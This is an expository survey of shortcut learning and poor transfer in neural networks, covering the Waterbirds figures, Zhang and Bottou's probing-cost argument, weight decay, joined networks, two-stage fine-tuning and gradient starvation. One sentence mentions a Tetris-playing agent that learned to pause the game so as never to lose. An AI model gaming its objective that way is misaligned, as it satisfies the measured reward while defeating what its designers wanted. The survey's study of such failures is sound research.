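# Shortcut learning under limited task supervision: why training on one objective yields representations that transfer poorly

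## Shortcuts, representations and two ways transfer fails

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a cue that its designers did not intend and that stops working when conditions change. In a standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a neural network that detects grass will label most cows correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and argued that they are symptoms of one problem. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the picture, and because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could use the hospital to guess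 the diagnosis fairly well.

Engineers often train a network on one large task and then reuse its representations for another. This can fail even if the network took no shortcut, because the second task may need features that the first did not. This problem is related to shortcut learning and easy to confuse with it, and some of the disagreement about the causes of the two comes from that confusion.

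### Features, representations and decision rules

Most layers of a typical classifier turn an input x, such as the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers, and a final layer takes weighted sums of those numbers to score the possible answers. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) define a feature as a function φ that turns an input into one number, such as how blue the background is. A representation Φ is a set of features, here those computed before the final layer. The output is w·Φ(x), where w holds the final layer's weights. Training adjusts the features and the weights together to reduce a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions averaged over the training examples.

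Features and weights together make up a decision rule, and Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data differ systematically from the training set, whereas the intended solution still works there. In their toy demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the answer. The people who made the images intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the training images marked shape, rather than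 position, as the relevant feature.

A shortcut becomes possible when the training data contain a spurious correlation, an association between a cue and the label that does not hold in general. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. Let u stand for the factors that determine the right answer and v for everything else in the input. If u and v are not independent in the training data, so that p(u,v) ≠ p(u)p(v), then v predicts the answer without influencing it, and a model may come to rely on v. They showed this with a robot controller whose training data always paired one instruction with camera viewpoint A and another with viewpoint B. When they gave the controller the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

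### A worked example with birds

Suppose a network must sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, with equally many of each. In 95% of the training images the background matches the label, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The accuracy of the rule "answer waterbird if the background is water, otherwise landbird" equals the share of images in which background and label match. The rule scores 95% on new images like the training ones, 50% (chance) on images where background and label are independent, and 5% where the link is reversed so that only 5% of images match. A change in the data while the task stays the same is called distribution shift.

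Now suppose that someone wants to reuse the same network to predict whether a bird's wings are dark or pale, and that half the birds of each type have dark wings, whatever the background. The usual test of whether a representation can support this is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on its features, using any labels of interest. If the representation contains only the colour of the background, the probe scores 50%, and more training data won't help, because the background is unrelated to wing colour.

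This second failure is a failure of cross-task transfer, the reuse of a representation for a target it was not trained on. It does not depend on the first failure, as a few hypothetical networks show. For simplicity, shape identifies the bird type perfectly in these examples.

| Features in the representation | Feature the final layer uses | Bird type, 95% agreement | Bird type, independent | Bird type, 5% agreement | Wing colour, by probe |
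|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Shape | Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Background, shape, wing colour | Background | 95% | 50% | 5% | 100% |

The network that represents only shape has learned the intended solution and works under any change of background, but it can't be used to predict wing colour. The network that represents all three features transfers perfectly to the wing-colour task, even though it fails badly when the background changes. The two failures also need different remedies. Training on images with balanced backgrounds would remove the incentive to use the background, but it would not add any incentive to represent wings.

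A real network may fail a linear probe for wing colour because it lacks the feature, or because it encodes the feature in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Zhang and Bottou point out that representations should not be judged by how much information they contain, since the raw pixels already contain all of it. A representation is useful because it puts that information in a format that a simple classifier can use. Fine-tuning, the other common way to reuse a network, continues the training of some or all of its weights on the new task. With enough labelled wings, a fine-tuned network can learn the feature it lacked, so good results after fine-tuning are weaker evidence than good probe results about what the original representation held.

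The bird example has a real counterpart. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of each class on the matching kind. Their dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. An ordinarily trained network scored 97.3% on average over test images weighted to the training mix, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A pure background rule would score zero on that group, so the network had evidently learned a good deal about birds and was leaning on the background as well. After a single pass through the training data, however, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, which is very nearly the background rule. The wing-colour half of the example is less far-fetched than it sounds, too. The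 technical report on the original photographs, *CUB 200 2011*, describes a vocabulary of 312 yes-or-no attributes, including belly colours. (Plumage and bird type are surely related in nature; the independence above is stipulated to keep the arithmetic clean.)

### Where the reuse of representations comes from

The idea that extra targets improve a representation is older than modern deep learning. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks to steer along a simulated road, shown as a single strip of 32 pixels. One version predicted only the steering direction, while another had eight more outputs, such as the position of the road's left edge and the number of lanes, all fed by the same hidden layer. Both were trained on the same images, but the second version's steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best single-task network. Caruana argued that a shared layer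 can develop features that no network trained on one of the tasks alone would develop. To check that the gain did not come merely from having more outputs, he shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which made them meaningless, and the advantage disappeared.

Computer vision later arrived at reuse by a different route, with one broad task in place of several narrow ones. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its best-known competition uses 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Sharif Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, took a network trained on those categories, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers to its features for a range of other tasks. On 200 species of bird, from the same photographs that went into Waterbirds, they reached 61.8% with some simple augmentation of the training images. The best method they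 listed that used no network features reached 56.8%, and it had the help of annotated body parts. (The comparison may flatter the network a little, since Caltech, which hosts the bird photographs, warns that they overlap with ImageNet.)

So a representation trained on one objective can transfer well, and any explanation of poor transfer has to allow for this. Part of the explanation, according to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), is that a network's first-layer features look much the same whatever the training task, while its last-layer features are specific to that task. It was less clear whether the number of categories also matters. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that experiments on subsets of ImageNet had reached conflicting conclusions about whether more categories or more images per category improved transfer more.

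### How much a training target pins down

"Few prediction targets" can describe different situations. With a single yes-or-no label, each image can provide at most one bit of information about the answer, as Alain and Bengio note. With 1,000 categories, it can provide about ten bits. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, the target may be one number that sums up a whole course of behaviour. This leaves room for odd solutions. Geirhos and colleagues mention a Tetris player that learned to pause the game so as never to lose. A language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) also has one objective, but the answer comes from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and depends on all the preceding text. It seems wrong to group it with the bird network just because both have one objective.

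Intuitively, a richer target constrains a network more because each additional demand rules out some representations that would otherwise work. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that fewer representations are good enough for N tasks than for a smaller number of them. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved a related theorem for classifiers in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They consider networks in which the probability of answer y given input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the representation, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is the list of final-layer weights for answer y.

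Take two such networks, with representations f and f′, that assign the same probabilities to every answer. Pick two answers, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The normalising constants cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

f(x)·[g(a) − g(b)] = f′(x)·[g′(a) − g′(b)].

Each pair of answers supplies one linear equation relating the two representations. If there are M independent equations, they can be solved, and f′ must equal f multiplied by some invertible matrix. A linear probe can then read the same information from either network. But M independent differences require at least M + 1 possible answers, and the bird network has only two. If its representation has 2,048 numbers, as in the widely used ResNet-50, the label determines one direction out of 2,048, and 1,000 categories would determine at most 999. Next-token prediction can meet this requirement, and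 Roeder and colleagues include GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models their theorem covers, classifying them under "multi-task pretraining".

The theorem assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible solution. It shows that two networks' representations will agree, but not what they will represent. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, address content more directly. They assume that hidden variables generate the data and that the label probabilities depend on certain linear combinations of those variables. An optimal network with enough dimensions recovers those combinations, and the loss leaves the remaining dimensions of its representation unconstrained. On this account, the number of classes is a poor guide to how much of the representation is constrained, because a thousand labels that all depend on the same five properties fix only five directions.

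Wing colour is one of the unconstrained dimensions in the bird network. The loss neither requires nor rules out this feature, so something else must determine whether the network represents it. Shape differs slightly because it would reduce the loss on the 5% of images where the background misleads, yet networks often underuse it.

Researchers have given four main explanations for poor transfer. Zhang and Bottou hold that training on one objective tends to discard features that add nothing to performance on the training data, so transfer requires richer representations than a single training run provides. Others attribute the problem to the optimiser, which learns easy features such as background colour first, leaving too little error to drive learning of harder ones such as shape. A more optimistic view is that the representation retains the harder features and only the final layer takes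 the shortcut, so refitting that layer on balanced data would largely fix the problem. Still others think the training tasks are too alike, and that a general representation will emerge once the tasks "collectively span the space" of the underlying data, as *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) puts it.

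## The view that one objective discards the features it does not need

Zhang and Bottou support this view with a short theorem about which features a training objective rewards and a looser claim about what training does with the features it doesn't reward. The theorem is hard to dispute, but the claim about training depends on experiments, and their results are less consistent.

### When one representation contains information that another lacks

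Let P be the distribution of the training data, inputs x together with labels y. Suppose that someone freezes a representation Φ and fits the best possible linear classifier to it, with unlimited data. The average loss that remains is the optimal probing cost,

C\*_P(Φ) = min_w E_P[ ℓ(w·Φ(x), y) ],

where ℓ is the loss on one example and E_P is the average over P. It is the score of an ideal linear probe, written as a loss, so lower is better.

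Extra features can never raise this cost, because the classifier can give them zero weight. So for any two representations, C\*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) ≤ C\*_P(Φ₂). If the union does strictly better, Φ₁ contains information not present in Φ₂. If the two sides are equal, Φ₂ already contains all the information in Φ₁. When this holds in both directions, so that

C\*_P(Φ₁) = C\*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C\*_P(Φ₂),

the two representations carry equivalent information. "Information" here means only what a linear classifier can use to predict y.

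Two networks can reach the same loss without learning equivalent features. For example, two networks trained to identify birds might each label 90% of photographs correctly but make mistakes on different ones. A classifier given both sets of features could then do better than either network, because each set contains information that the other lacks.

Now suppose that training finds a representation with the lowest possible cost. Many representations may tie for this, and the theorem is that any two of them carry equivalent information on P. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are two such representations, their union has a cost no higher than that of Φ₁ or Φ₂, because adding features cannot raise the cost. Its cost also cannot be lower, because theirs is already the lowest possible, so all three costs are equal.

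For the usual convex losses, averaging the outputs of two such networks therefore does not improve performance on P. In practice it usually helps a little, because training stops short of the optimum.

### Why nothing follows for new data

Half of that proof fails when the data change. Suppose that beak shape and foot shape each identify waterbirds perfectly in the training photographs, and that one network represents only beaks while another represents only feet. Both networks are optimal on P, so combining them would not improve performance on P.

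Let Q be a new distribution in which all the birds are swimming with their feet under water. The union still does at least as well as the feet alone, because that step holds for any distribution. But the other step required that nothing could beat the feet network, and training ensured this only on P. On Q the feet network does no better than chance while the beak network works as well as before, so C\*_Q(beak ∪ feet) < C\*_Q(feet). The two representations were equivalent on P but perform very differently on Q, and no measurement on P could have shown which one would fail.

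Q may also contain the same photographs with different labels, such as wing colour instead of bird type. The argument therefore applies to both distribution shift and cross-task transfer.

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) compared networks that performed about equally well on their training task. Some learned only that task, while others had an extra objective that rewarded them for preserving chosen properties of the image. On a dataset of simple rendered scenes, every network scored exactly 100% on the training task. When the experimenters froze the networks and fitted new tasks with very few labels, the plain networks averaged 0.641 and those with the extra objective 0.604. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, training scores differed by only 0.004 on average, but the networks with the extra objective were ahead by 0.17 on the new tasks.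 Networks that did equally well in training could therefore differ widely in how well they transferred, and which kind did better depended on the new tasks.

A network that represented both beaks and feet would also be optimal on P, though, so the theorem does not show that training discards anything. The lean and rich representations score equally well on the objective, so something else must lead training to the lean one.

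### Weight decay as a pressure against redundant features

Zhang and Bottou attribute that pressure to the training process. In their account, which they call oversimplified, training explores possible features more or less at random and tends to keep a feature if it adds something to those the network already has. If the other features already contain its information on P, losing it does not hurt performance on P, and the network may not keep it. The feature might still have been useful on Q, or alongside different features.

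Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, makes the pressure to discard unneeded features explicit. Training updates keep rebuilding the weights of features that reduce the loss, but not those of redundant features. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, with and without weight decay on CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories. They then froze each trained network and fitted a linear probe to CIFAR-100. They also ran the experiment from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

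| Training task, then probed task | Weight decay | Accuracy on training task | Accuracy of probe on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | None | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | Slight | 94.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | None | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | Slight | 76.8% | 75.9% |

Weight decay improved the network's performance on its own task but made its features less useful for the other task. Transfer performance fell by 20 points from the ten-category task to the 100-category task and by only 3 points in the other direction, as one would expect if training on 100 categories constrains more of the representation than training on ten. The paper gives two different values for the strength of the decay, so the exact setting is uncertain. Zhang and Bottou mention neural collapse, in which examples of a class come to share nearly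 the same representation, as a related kind of impoverishment.

In language models, weight decay seems to have the opposite effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay. More decay generally improved linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles, at every layer. Up to a point, it also improved results after fine-tuning on twelve tasks. For one model, trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising the decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the loss on held-out text, from 2.609 to 2.621, but noticeably improved performance after fine-tuning.

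Weight decay therefore does not always destroy transferable features. One possible reason for the different results is that the language models had far more possible answers to tell apart, so fewer of their features may have been redundant. They were also trained with a different optimiser, which makes the strengths of the decay hard to compare. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger decay curbs overfitting to the training text and puts information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily, though they describe the evidence for these mechanisms as correlational. In both experiments, a model that performed better on its training objective could be worse for reuse, which agrees with the theorem.

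### Joining networks that differ only in their random seed

If a single training run keeps one of many equivalent sets of features, another run should keep a different set, and combining the two should help little on the original task but a lot on new ones. Zhang and Bottou tested this by training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which affects the initial weights and the order of the training examples, among other things. They froze the networks, concatenated their features, and trained one linear classifier on the combined features. One of the new tasks was iNaturalist 2018, a large dataset of species photographs.

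| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist probe | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5M | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One much wider ResNet-50 | 375M | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained jointly | 94M | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Two trained separately, then joined | 47M | 77.6% | 43.3% | 76.1% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94M | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
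| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235M | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The wide network and the ten joined ones score almost the same on ImageNet but differ by 11 points on iNaturalist, so size alone evidently does not supply the missing features. Joining ten copies of a deeper network, the ResNet-152, raised the iNaturalist result from 39.7% to 52.7%.

The fairest comparison is between the four networks trained jointly and the four trained separately, because both use the same architecture and give the probe the same number of features. Separate training was better by 4.7 points. A single ResNet-50 trails the four separate ones by 8.6 points, so training four networks jointly closes nearly half of that gap. The rest is harder to explain unless separate runs find different features.

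The jointly trained version also relied almost entirely on one of its four parts. When Zhang and Bottou fitted a classifier to each part alone, one reached 74.3% on ImageNet and the others reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. This looks like gradient starvation, in which features learned early leave little error for others to reduce, and it suggests that some useful features never form.

Other features seem to form and then disappear. In another experiment, Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a ResNet-18 at regular intervals during a single run with large training steps, and joined the features of all five. They then used the joined features to sort images into five new categories, given one or five examples of each. The joined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot. If the final network had kept every feature in usable form,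 the earlier snapshots should have added little. This is the most direct evidence that training discards features, although the experiment doesn't show whether they vanished or only became hard for a simple classifier to read.

Joining the features of several networks also helps under distribution shift within one task. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumours, Zhang and Bottou trained on three hospitals and tested on another. Ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Starting from the joined features of 20 networks raised the average to 76.5% and cut the standard deviation to 0.5 points. Much of a single network's weakness was therefore that its accuracy at the new hospital depended on the seed.

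### Two-stage fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gains little from a rich set of joined features. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned ten joined networks on iNaturalist as a single model, accuracy was 64.4%, practically the same as the 64.2% of one fine-tuned ResNet-50.

They think this happens because fine-tuning is itself a single training run on one objective, so it impoverishes the features again. To avoid this, they proposed two-stage fine-tuning, which fine-tunes each network separately on the new task, then freezes them all and trains a linear classifier on their combined features. On iNaturalist this gave 68.4% with four networks and 69.1% with ten, compared with 67.0% for the wide network with 375 million parameters after ordinary fine-tuning.

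Richer features may not explain the whole gain from two-stage fine-tuning. Averaging the predictions of the separately fine-tuned networks worked almost as well as joining their features, and averaging several models often improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel. The advantage of ten networks over one also fell from about 12 points with a probe to 5 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently recovers or newly learns much of what the probe could not extract.

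How much this matters probably depends on the amount of labelled data for the new task. In one comparison by Meng and colleagues, the later tasks depended on the properties that the extra objective had preserved. The objective raised scores by 0.17 with 1 to 16 examples of each kind, and by 0.02 with full supervision, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

### A training mixture that already contains the target task

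Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* that training on more varied data does not guarantee that a network will learn the features a later task needs, even if that task is in the training mixture. They ask whether a network pretrained on a mixture of distributions, and then probed on one of them, can match a network trained directly on that one with unlimited data. Their counterexample needs only two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four possible inputs.

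In each of the four component distributions, half the examples fall on one point and a quarter fall on each of two others. The last column of the table shows a mixture of 40% P₁, 10% P₂, 30% P₃ and 20% P₄ (proportions chosen here for illustration).

| Input (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | + | 50% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 32.5% |
| (−1, 0) | + | 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 17.5% |
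| (0, +1) | − | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 27.5% |
| (0, −1) | − | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% | 22.5% |

Each component is easy to solve on its own. The rule "answer + if φ₁ is above 0.5" is always right on P₁, and a similar rule on φ₁ solves P₂. Equally simple rules on φ₂ solve P₃ and P₄.

No linear rule classifies every point in the mixture correctly. The two positive points lie on opposite sides of the origin, so any straight line with both on its positive side has the origin there too. The two negative points also lie on opposite sides of the origin, so classifying them correctly as well would require the origin to be on both sides of the line, which is impossible. The best linear rule therefore misclassifies only the rarest point, here (−1, 0). The rule "answer + if φ₁ is above 0.5" does this, with an error of 17.5%, and adding φ₂ cannot reduce that error.

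Suppose the network therefore keeps only φ₁, and we freeze it and fit a new linear classifier for each component. These classifiers are perfect on P₁ and P₂. On P₃, the negative examples have φ₁ = 0 and the positive ones are split between +1 and −1, so a single threshold classifies at most 75% of examples correctly. The same holds for P₄, although direct training would have scored 100% on both P₃ and P₄.

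The network can discard the feature a component needs even when that component makes up a large share of the training mixture. It loses the feature needed for P₃, which makes up 30% of the training data, but keeps the one needed for P₂, which makes up 10%. If one of the negative points had been the rarest, the network would have kept φ₂ instead and performed worse on P₁ and P₂.

### What the counterexample assumes

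The example is correct as arithmetic. Whether it describes real networks depends on three assumptions.

**Sparsity bias.** The example depends on a tendency to drop features that don't reduce training error, because the loss alone does not stop the network from keeping φ₂. Yang and colleagues prove that a feature correlated with the label in one component stays correlated in almost every mixture, and φ₂ is weakly correlated with the label here. The bias must therefore be fairly strong, since using φ₂ would slightly lower a smooth loss of the kind that networks usually train on, even though it would not prevent any errors.

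Yang and colleagues cite *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) as evidence of such a bias. In it, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues trained image networks without weight decay and measured the average share of features near the output that were active for an image, counting near-duplicates as one. The share was typically 50–60% with small training steps and 10–20% with large ones, which also gave better accuracy on the training task. So a sparsity bias exists, but its strength depends on how the network is trained.

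This bias is also not quite the one the counterexample requires, because a feature that responds to few images is still in the representation, and a later task may depend on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured error on the training task, not transfer, so their results make the loss of useful features plausible but do not demonstrate it.

Yang and colleagues accept that if a network fitted the whole mixture perfectly, transfer to the mixture's components would be trivial, because the network would already solve each of them. They consider this unrealistic for broad mixtures, where a network may overfit the common parts and underfit the rare ones. That seems right for language models, which finish training with a substantial loss, but not for small image networks. In the experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, sparse features formed while the loss was still high, and the networks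 fitted the data later, once the step size decreased. A network can thus select its features under the conditions the counterexample describes and still end with almost no training error.

Even perfect training would protect performance only on the tasks in the mixture. The network that recognised waterbirds by their feet made no training errors but failed on swimming birds.

In the toy example, the error stays above zero only because the network can't compute anything except φ₁ and φ₂. The absolute value of φ₁ is 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one, so a network with one more nonlinear step could compute it and solve the mixture and all four components from φ₁ alone. The frozen network therefore lacks only linearly usable information, as defined above. This is milder than the loss that Meng and colleagues analyse, in which a representation gives identical features to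 two inputs that need different answers, so no classifier can separate them.

**Fine-tuning as a linear operation.** Fine-tuning could supply that nonlinear step, so Yang and colleagues need a reason why it would not. They assume that fine-tuning on a small dataset moves the weights only slightly, from w to w′. The output is then close to its first-order approximation,

f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) + Σⱼ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ) · ∂f(x; w)/∂wⱼ.

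The derivatives on the right depend on the input and the pretrained weights, which are now fixed. They behave like a fixed set of features, one for each weight, and fine-tuning only adjusts how much each one contributes. On this view, fine-tuning is a linear probe on a much larger representation, and if the pattern of the four points occurs in that representation, fine-tuning can't overcome it either.

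*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) reports that theory establishes the approximation for infinitely wide, randomly initialised networks trained with a squared loss, while the support for pretrained language models is empirical. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that some fine-tuning of language models can behave this way "under certain conditions". *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) adds that the approximation often fails for networks of ordinary width but tends to hold in fine-tuning, where the weights of many pretrained models change relatively little. It is therefore safest when the new dataset is small and the weights change little.

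Even where the approximation holds, the conclusion is weaker than it appears. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its final layer, but it has 23.5 million weights and therefore 23.5 million of these derivative features. A feature missing from the 2,048 may well be available among them. The counterexample shows that fine-tuning could fail in this larger space, but not that the pattern it relies on is common there. On iNaturalist, accuracy rose from 37.9% with a probe to 64.2% with fine-tuning, which suggests that much can be recovered when there are enough labels.

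### The same training budget, divided

Beyond the toy example, Yang and colleagues mostly reinterpret earlier findings. These include the gaps of 3 and 9 points that remained in two tests after last-layer retraining, and genomic models that did worse than small networks trained directly on the task. They ran one new experiment to test whether richer features require more training. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 450,000 steps and compared it with sets of networks that shared 400,000 steps between them.

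| Networks joined | Steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist probe | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Five briefly trained networks, joined into one model, did slightly worse than one fully trained network on ImageNet but 12.5 points better on iNaturalist. The joined model took less training overall, though it needs about five times as much compute to run.

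This comparison isolates the cause less well than the earlier one with jointly trained networks, because the probe receives five times as many features from the five networks as from the one. There is also no result for a single network stopped after 80,000 steps, so part of the gain might come from stopping early, before training has pruned the features, rather than from combining different seeds. Both explanations are compatible with the view that long training on one objective narrows a representation, but they imply different remedies, either training for less time or training more networks.

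## The view that easy features crowd out harder ones

Zhang and Bottou think that chance largely determines which of several equivalent features a network keeps. Other researchers think the outcome is predictable. They expect the bird network to rely on the background whatever the random seed, because the colour of a background is easier to compute than the shape of a bird. Either feature would satisfy the objective, so the optimiser and the architecture determine which one the network uses. The tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are easy to compute, even when harder ones predict as well or better, is usually called simplicity bias.

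### Digits stacked on vehicles

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset to measure how strong the tendency is. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST in one half and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in the other. Images in one class always pair a zero with a car, and images in the other always pair a one with a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label, but telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck.

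They trained four standard image networks on these pairs and then randomised one half of the test images at a time, by swapping in the same half of a randomly chosen image. With random digits, the networks fell to chance, although every photograph still matched its label. With random photographs, almost nothing changed, not even the networks' confidence. Yet one of the four architectures reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from. It could learn to recognise the vehicles, but its answers did not depend on them when digits were available. (The test looks only at outputs, so it can't tell whether the network lacks vehicle features or has them and ignores them.)

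The same paper measures how easy, or simple, a feature is by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. In one artificial dataset, a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes, while on each of the other coordinates the classes alternate in bands, so a boundary needs several pieces. Networks relied only on the one-threshold coordinate, even when there were 249 of the others.

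Shah and colleagues then blurred the easy coordinate so that it could classify only 95% of examples correctly, and left the banded coordinates fully predictive. The networks scored about 95% on new data, and fell to chance when the easy coordinate was randomised. The same networks reached 100% when trained on data without that coordinate, so the extra input had made them worse. With it, their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions one by one instead of learning the banded coordinates, which would have classified them correctly.

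Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks that classify textures can learn from a few coarse, slowly varying components of the image even though the many finer ones predict better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent prioritizes the shortcut in a small artificial problem where the intended rule depends on two inputs jointly.

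### How one feature starves another

The standard explanation starts from the loss. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the network's output be a weighted sum of features, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ(x). The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right, and grows with confidence. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

−∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = y·φⱼ(x) · 1/(1 + e^m).

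The first part, y·φⱼ(x), measures how well feature j agrees with the label on this example. The second part is the same for every feature and depends only on the margin m. It equals 0.5 when m = 0 and falls to about 0.018 once an easy feature has brought the margin to 4, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the right answer. A harder feature that agrees with the label just as well then receives about 28 times less signal than it would have at the start.

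Because all features share this factor, the easy feature needs some other advantage to contribute more than the rest. Suppose two features both match the label perfectly, but one is three times as large: φ₁ = 3y and φ₂ = y. If both weights start at zero, w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂, and each unit of w₁ also adds three times as much to the output. The first feature therefore supplies nine tenths of the margin. When m reaches 4, the first feature contributes 3.6 and the second 0.4, although the second could have supplied the whole margin alone. If conditions change and the first feature points the wrong way, the margin becomes −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2, and the model is confidently wrong. In a deep network, the harder feature is at a further disadvantage because earlier layers must first build it, and the gradient that trains them is multiplied by the same shrinking factor.

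The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ\* the network's final response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

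dzⱼ\*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if making i stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to j. They proved that this happens with two overlapping features of unequal strength, for a network with two classes, logistic loss and weight decay. The proof treats the output as linear in the weights, the same approximation that Yang and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs of the network. This penalises large margins, so the network gains little by becoming more confident on examples that the easy feature already explains. In the linearised analysis, every example ends up with the same margin, so the network must account for the exceptions as well as the rest. Pezeshki and colleagues tried this on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training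 images. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The penalty does change the loss, and for this task the experimenters used a variant that they tuned separately for blond and dark hair. But the penalty contains no information about gender, so it seems fair to count the result as evidence that the labels alone don't determine which features a network uses.

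A second experiment used MNIST digits coloured red or green. The labels said whether the digit was below 5, but a quarter of them were deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey images. The decoupled network had still learned colour, and when the experimenters erased the digits and left the colour, it did as badly as the ordinary network. But it had also learned the digits, and because it was less confident in colour, the digits could outweigh colour in its predictions. One reason for caution is that the experimenters tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, which a user would not have.

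This experiment is also weaker evidence of simplicity bias than it looks. Digit shape could predict at most 75% of the noisy labels, less than colour did, so even a statistically ideal learner would have relied on colour.

### Predictivity and availability

Demonstrating a bias towards easy features requires varying how easy a feature is without also varying how well it predicts. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues did this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). They use "predictivity" for the share of examples that a feature classifies correctly by itself. Their term for ease is "availability", which covers whatever makes a network use a feature more than the statistics warrant, such as its size or the number of steps needed to extract it.

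In their main experiment, each input was a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s **w**_s + α_c z_c **w**_c,

where z_s is the shortcut feature, z_c is the intended or "core" feature, and **w**_s and **w**_c are random directions. Moving the class averages of z_s and z_c sets their predictivity, and the multipliers α_s and α_c set their availability. Because the experimenters know how they generated the data, they can compute the best possible classifier and ask how much more a trained network relies on the shortcut than that classifier does.

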